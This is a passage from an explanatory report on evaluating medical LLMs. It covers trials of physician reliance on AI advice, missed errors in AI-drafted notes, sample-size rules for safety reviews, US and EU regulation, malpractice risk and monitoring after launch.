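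*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with an LLM scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. AI assistance seems to help more now than it did in 2024, but physicians still get only part of the benefit the LLM could provide.

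The timing of the advice may also matter, since a suggestion to ask about fever is more useful while the patient is still in the room. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which an LLM made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. It argues that the value of such a system depends on how its suggestions fit into the physician's reasoning, as well as on how good they are.

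### Whether clinicians notice errors

Physicians who ignore good advice can also accept bad advice. The clearest test is a randomised trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and each worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

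*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the group offered advice with planted errors scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group offered sound advice scored 90%. The loss among physicians who read the faulty advice was probably larger than 14 points, because the averages include others who never asked for advice. Neither the training nor access to ordinary medical references protected the physicians who read the faulty advice.

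Junior clinicians may do worse. Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which they read medical information from GPT-4o and spotted only 15.8% of the hallucinations. About one in eight found none, and the group was no better at finding dangerous hallucinations than the others. The encounters were simulated, so experienced doctors treating their own patients might well catch more.

#### Errors in emergency discharge documents

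The kind of error also affects whether a clinician catches it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents written from standard templates or drafted by an LLM that ran on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of which had LLM drafts that a doctor then checked and signed.

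The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the LLM had expanded wrongly. Even with numbers this small, the gap is too wide to be chance. A made-up finding clashes with what the doctor remembers of the child, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like routine tidying. The doctor who wrote the abbreviation already knows what it means and may read past the error. The next person to open the record doesn't have that knowledge, so the misreading of "FGC" in Kenya matters more than it seems to.

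None of the errors left in the 117 physicians' records was seriously consequential, and the families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But the trial took place in one hospital and didn't follow the children's health after they went home.

Doctors can also make a draft worse. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write notes for 50 patients, with and without an LLM's draft. On a scale from 1 to 5, notes written with the draft scored 4.23 for completeness and notes written without it scored 4.03, according to JUCM. The unedited drafts scored 4.34. The physicians may have cut details they thought unnecessary, which is reasonable in a discharge note, but a hospital shouldn't assume that every edit improves the draft.

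#### Physicians and a wrong AI label

Doctors who miss an error at first might notice it from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

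The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both kinds of patient. It worked moderately well in the first experiment and did nothing in the second, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
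| Gave the drug to patients labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to patients labelled barely sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, labelled highly sensitive | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, labelled barely sensitive | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the wrong label led physicians to withhold a useful drug from some patients. Given how often they treated each group, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others. The label seemed correct because the physicians had acted on it. They could have detected the error by looking only at treated patients, 70% of whom recovered whatever their label. In the second experiment, the physicians gave most of the "highly sensitive" patients a useless drug and came to believe it worked.

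How reliable the physicians thought the AI was, and their general attitude to AI, made no measurable difference to how often they gave the drug.

In this artificial setting, the physicians had no history, test results or knowledge of the disease, so trusting the label at the start was sensible. Vinas and colleagues accept that following it could count as reasonable deference instead of bias. They also didn't tell the participants whether anyone had tested the AI, and the label came from a fictitious classification system, not an LLM that explains itself. Even so, the ratings at the end are hard to excuse, because the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by then. Doctors in a clinic usually have less to learn from, since patients seldom report back straight away and differ from one another.

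#### Experience and explanations

Experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but studies disagree about how much better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

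A Columbia University study had a more encouraging result, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Physicians' diagnoses stayed equally accurate when an AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. One possible reason the mammogram experiment turned out differently is that its first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Doctors who use a good LLM every day have a similar reason to trust it.

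Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor can check the reasoning. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time. They lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, because the wrong answers came with equally persuasive explanations.

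The average effect was still positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

On these figures, explanations help on average whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, and at 95% the gain would be 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues could therefore find that AI helped physicians while the trial in Pakistan found that it hurt them, because GPT-5.4 was mostly right and the Pakistani researchers had planted errors. Both results can hold in the same hospital if the LLM improves the average plan but misleads doctors about a few patients.

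The average doesn't settle whether explanations are worthwhile, though, because they help some patients and harm others. A few missed heart attacks could outweigh many small improvements. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

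### Measuring what clinicians miss

A hospital can measure this by copying the design of the Kenyan record review and saving the clinician's first notes, the LLM's advice and the final notes for a random sample of patients. Reviewers then count how often sound advice and faulty advice each reached the final notes. They should report mistakes that were already in the first notes separately from those the LLM added, since endorsing a mistake is a different failure from introducing one.

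The number of edits is a poor measure of how well doctors catch errors. The doctors in the children's emergency department edited 83% of the drafts and still missed most of the wrong abbreviations. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians correcting names, doses and details of tests, but also turning paragraphs into lists and moving text between headings, so a heavily edited note may contain no corrections.

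Real errors are rare, so a sample of records may include too few to show how well clinicians catch them. In practice sessions with invented patients, organisers can plant errors in half of the cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 72 physicians and put deliberate errors in the LLM advice for three of six cases. The sessions need to include sound advice because a doctor who rejects everything will catch every error. Organisers should therefore measure both the share of errors that clinicians catch and the share of sound advice that they reject. The planted errors should include wrong abbreviations and missing questions as well as wrong doses.

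The organisers can also test whether clinicians should write down their own plan before they see the LLM's, by using each order for half of the practice cases. In Kenya, the officers made notes before asking for advice and left them unchanged in most consultations. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the AI's label before deciding anything, and most followed it. The two settings differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint that writing first protects clinicians against bad advice but also makes them ignore more good advice.

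## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use

A hospital can't decide whether an LLM is safe in general, because the same fault can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose an LLM's plan for a 34-year-old woman with cystitis leaves out the question about fever. A urologist who reads the plan as a second opinion has probably already asked her. A newly qualified doctor may not have, and if the plan goes straight to the patient's phone, nobody will ask. So before anyone looks at the reviewers' scores, the hospital should write down who will read the advice and what that person will be able to check.

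### Which faults matter most in each use

A specialist who wants a second opinion already has a plan, so if the model omits something, the specialist usually loses only a chance to improve that plan. A persuasive error, such as an invented finding or a confident wrong diagnosis, is worse because it can lead the specialist to abandon a good plan. Reviewers should count how often the model's advice would have improved the specialist's plan and how often it would have made the plan worse. Even harmless advice isn't worth the time it takes to read if it never improves a plan.

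Omissions become the most important errors when the reader is a junior clinician, who may not know that a dangerous diagnosis is missing or that a drug needs a blood test first. Wrong doses matter nearly as much, because someone who has never prescribed the drug is likely to copy them.

If no clinician checks the advice, every fault can reach the patient. The system also relies on the patient for information, so it has to ask for missing facts, and it has to recognise when to hand over to a person. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, thinks such uses may need stricter controls because patients are less able to spot errors. Excess caution also matters more, since no doctor will cancel a needless trip to the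 emergency department.

### What a sample can rule out

A review that finds no severe faults doesn't prove that the system makes none. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all free of severe faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers find no severe faults in 60 cases, the true rate could still be about 5%. The Kenyan record review covered 1,469 consultations, and even if it had found no severe faults, the true rate could have been about 0.2%. In a clinic with 20,000 consultations a year, 5% would mean 1,000 severe faults and 0.2% would mean 40.

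Real systems do make severe faults, so the organisers need to know how many cases to review if they find one or two:

| Severe faults found | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 5% | Above 1% | Above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 125 | 630 | 6,300 |

A rule that allows no faults in the sample will reject many good systems. A system with a true fault rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 300 cases without a fault only 22% of the time. If the rule allowed up to two faults in 630 cases, the same system would pass 39% of the time. The organisers have to choose the rule before they start, or they will be tempted to extend the sample until the result looks acceptable.

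Retesting causes a similar problem. A system with severe faults in 5% of its answers has less than a 5% chance of getting through a 60-case test without one. If the vendor makes five attempts, each with new cases and an ineffective prompt change, the chance of passing at least once rises to 21%. A hospital should ask how many tests the vendor ran before the one it advertises.

These limits also assume that the cases are a random sample and that reviewers spot every severe fault. If reviewers spot only half, the true rate could be nearly 10% even if they find none in 60 cases. A sample that is large enough overall may also include very few of the patients at most risk. If 5% of a clinic's patients are pregnant, 60 cases will include about three of them, and finding no severe faults in three cases rules out only rates above 63%. Organisers should include extra cases from small, high-risk groups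 and report them separately.

### Ten contraception cases

A small study with perfect scores shows how much the limits matter. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* (Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the clinical search tool OpenEvidence on ten fictitious cases. One patient was a smoker who had previously had a blood clot in a deep vein, and another took lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that oestrogen makes less effective. Two gynaecologists compared each answer with a list of mandatory and optional items from guidelines, without knowing which system had written the answer. An answer was unacceptable if a mandatory item was missing or wrong.

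All three systems got every mandatory item right in all ten cases. The researchers reported 100% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 100%, so the results are compatible with a system that fails more than one patient in four. The three results don't amount to 30 independent cases, because all three systems were tested on the same ten, which may have been easy.

Even that interval is generous, because it assumes a random sample, while Psilopatis and colleagues chose the cases to cover a range of situations. They also gave each system all ten cases in a single chat, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Most of the cases state the deciding fact, such as the previous clot, so they test whether a system knows the rule but not whether it would have asked about that fact. The two gynaecologists resolved their disagreements by discussion, and the researchers published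 no agreement statistics.

The researchers call the work an exploratory feasibility study, and it is a fair one. It gives a clinic good reason to test these systems on 60 or more of its own patients, but not enough evidence to use them without that test.

### How many faults reach the patient

The share of severe faults that reaches patients depends on how many the clinician catches:

rate reaching patients = rate in the answers × (1 − share caught)

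Suppose a hospital decides that severe faults may reach at most 1% of patients. The table shows how many clean cases it needs. The 80% for specialists is an assumption, and the 16% for junior clinicians is the share of hallucinations they spotted in the study that Ashoo describes.

| Who checks | Share of faults caught | Highest acceptable rate in the answers | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
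| Specialist | 80% | 5% | 60 |
| Junior clinician | 16% | 1.2% | 250 |
| Nobody | 0% | 1% | 300 |

On these figures, a junior clinician's check adds little protection, so the hospital needs nearly as much evidence as it would for advice that nobody checks. The study tested only one kind of error, so the share that clinicians catch in practice could be quite different. A hospital should use planted errors to measure how many its own clinicians catch before relying on them as a safeguard.

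The 1% limit is only an example. A sensible limit depends on how often severe faults happen without the LLM, so the organisers also need to score the clinic's current care on the same cases. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering comparing generative AI with either a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. The panel is the harder test. A system that only matches the median is worse than half of the doctors it might replace, though it could still help a clinic that has trouble finding doctors.

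### Whether a physician must decide

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that a physician must be responsible for treatment decisions. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and there is often no single correct answer. Trials leave out many kinds of patient, and patients may want something the trial didn't measure. Good doctors therefore depart from the textbook answer, and Parsons and Rodman write that "someone must answer for that deviation", which an AI system can't do because it has nothing to lose.

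Parsons and Rodman's argument would hold even if the model knew everything in the literature, which makes it stronger than the one physicians' organisations usually make. In October 2026, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies rejected the claim that AI is better informed than doctors, as Littrell (2026) reported in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*. That position gets weaker each time a new model does better on a test.

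They say, however, that a clinician really owns a decision only if the clinician still reasons about it and has a stake in the result. A doctor who signs 200 plans in an afternoon has legal responsibility for them but does little of the reasoning.

Ashoo argues that a physician verifying an answer has to check that the sources exist, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. Checking a citation is quick, but the last step can mean redoing the whole analysis, and Ashoo asks how much work the AI has then saved. The expert who named the errors in herbal prescriptions needed almost six minutes per prescription. At that speed, a service that issues 1,000 plans a day would need about 100 hours of expert time daily, so reviewing every output in depth isn't feasible at that scale.

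Holding a system back can also harm patients, because they then get only the care available without it. On the NOHARM benchmark, doing nothing was more dangerous than following any of the LLMs. This is a strong argument for using a system where patients would otherwise get no care or wait a long time for it, but a much weaker one in a hospital where a specialist is available to write the plan. In the Kenyan trial, where clinics already provided care, adding the LLM made no clear difference to outcomes.

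The best arrangement probably depends on the decision. A clinician should make any choice that involves a real trade-off for the patient or could cause lasting harm, with enough time to think it through. Narrow, repetitive decisions with firm rules, such as renewing a stable prescription after set checks, need little of the judgement that Parsons and Rodman want to protect. For those, checking a random sample could be enough if the system reliably hands anything unusual to a clinician.

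### The rules in late 2026

#### Software that advises clinicians in the US

A US law of 2016 exempts some decision support software from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, interprets the law's four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
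- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace the professional's judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives only one recommendation doesn't strictly meet the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. An LLM that recommends nitrofurantoin to the woman's doctor could therefore avoid the device rules. It would be a device if it advised the woman directly or read a photograph of her tongue. Software that advises on urgent decisions also fails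 the conditions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

The FDA recommends that the software tell the clinician about missing or unexpected data, which would help with the omissions that reviewers find most often. But the fourth condition depends on what the software's maker intends, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors accept most of its recommendations. Exempt products don't need FDA clearance, so a hospital's own review may be the only independent test they get.

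#### Generative AI that counts as a device

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 responses. The discussion paper proposes no rules. It suggests grading risk by how independently the software acts and how bad a wrong output would be, so that software which autonomously prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat would rank below software which autonomously starts stroke treatment. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes five ways to confirm that a device works in the clinic:

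1. Test it on past patients' records.
2. Run it in "shadow" mode, where staff record its advice but don't use it.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Run a study that follows patients forward, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

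MedTech Dive reported in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, none of them generative. Innolitics counts one product with an LLM, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Either way, US hospitals cannot yet rely on the FDA to have tested a free-text diagnostic system.

#### The EU and the US state medical boards

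The EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including medical devices. The EU's existing law on medical devices still applies in the meantime.

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Doctors should be ready to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation and should document why they rejected one. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard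 of care even if the patient does well. When nobody can trace how a model reached its answer, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation.

The boards have power over doctors but not over software, so under this policy they can hold nobody responsible when an AI acts without a doctor, as is already happening in Utah. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Doctronic chatbot that renews prescriptions without a doctor and that the state's medical board wants halted. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah officials waived the rules that would have prevented this and that the FDA signalled it wouldn't intervene. In October the state went further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI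 pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup on AI that works with little or no physician supervision.

### The legal risk of overruling the AI

Malpractice law could discourage the independent checking that hospitals count on. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which mock jurors considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem. The experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,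 study finds* (2025).

In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the experiments don't show what happens to a doctor who follows bad advice. A doctor who correctly overrules an AI will seldom end up in court, because the patient comes to no harm. The study also concerned scans, where the AI answers yes or no. A jury might be more forgiving when a treatment plan has several reasonable options.

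Even so, doctors who know about these results have a reason to agree with the AI or to order an extra test. If they do, they will catch a smaller share of errors, and the safety margin in the hospital's calculation will shrink.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, so a hospital that publishes its review results, including how often the system raises false alarms, may also be protecting its doctors. A follow-up experiment with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's behaviour also matters. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could lower the legal risk, if doctors have time to do it.

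In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants new laws to make vendors liable for harm when a doctor used a product as intended, and to make hospitals share responsibility if they required its use. Current contracts can protect vendors instead. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a heart screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Hospitals should read the licence before they sign it, and doctors should be free to ignore a tool's advice if they will be held responsible for the result.

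### After launch

A review covers one version of a system, but the company behind a cloud model can change it without the hospital noticing. Innolitics advises product makers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and hospitals can ask for the same terms. Hospitals should also keep a private set of test cases and rerun it after every change, because a vendor that has seen the cases could tune the system to them.

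A monthly sample of real answers can catch declines from other causes, such as new patient groups or new staff habits. Suppose the review estimated that 1% of answers had severe faults. Experts who read 200 random answers a month would then expect to find about two. If the hospital pauses the system whenever they find six or more, it will have a false alarm about once in five years and will have about a four in five chance of catching a rise to 4% within the first month. A rise to 2% would trigger the alarm in only about one month in five, so reviewers should also add up the results over several months.

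The decision table below uses the 1% limit for severe faults that reach patients. For advice that nobody checks, it uses a stricter 0.1% limit, because more patients are likely to use such a system and no clinician can catch its errors. These numbers should change with the hospital's own limit and the share of errors its clinicians catch.

| Use | Evidence needed | Stopping rule | Monitoring after launch |
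|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion for a specialist | 60 random cases with no severe fault, or 95 with one; specialists catch at least 80% of planted errors; the advice improves more plans than it spoils | Pause if specialists catch less than 80% in a repeat session, or if the same severe fault reaches two patients | Rerun the private test cases after every change; read a sample of cases in which the specialist changed the plan |
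| Advice to a junior clinician | 250 random cases with no severe fault, or 400 with one; extra cases from high-risk groups; a period in shadow mode; a measured catch rate | Pause at six severe faults in a monthly sample of 200, or after any serious injury that the advice may have contributed to | Compare first notes, advice and final notes in the monthly sample; count omissions separately; repeat the planted-error sessions |
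| Advice that no clinician checks | One narrow task; 3,000 random cases with no severe fault; a trial against current care; a staged release in which physicians first check every answer | Stop after any missed emergency, or any death or serious injury that the advice may have caused, until investigators know why | Phone a random sample of patients; have clinicians read every handover and a sample of answers that should have led to one; rerun the private test cases every night |
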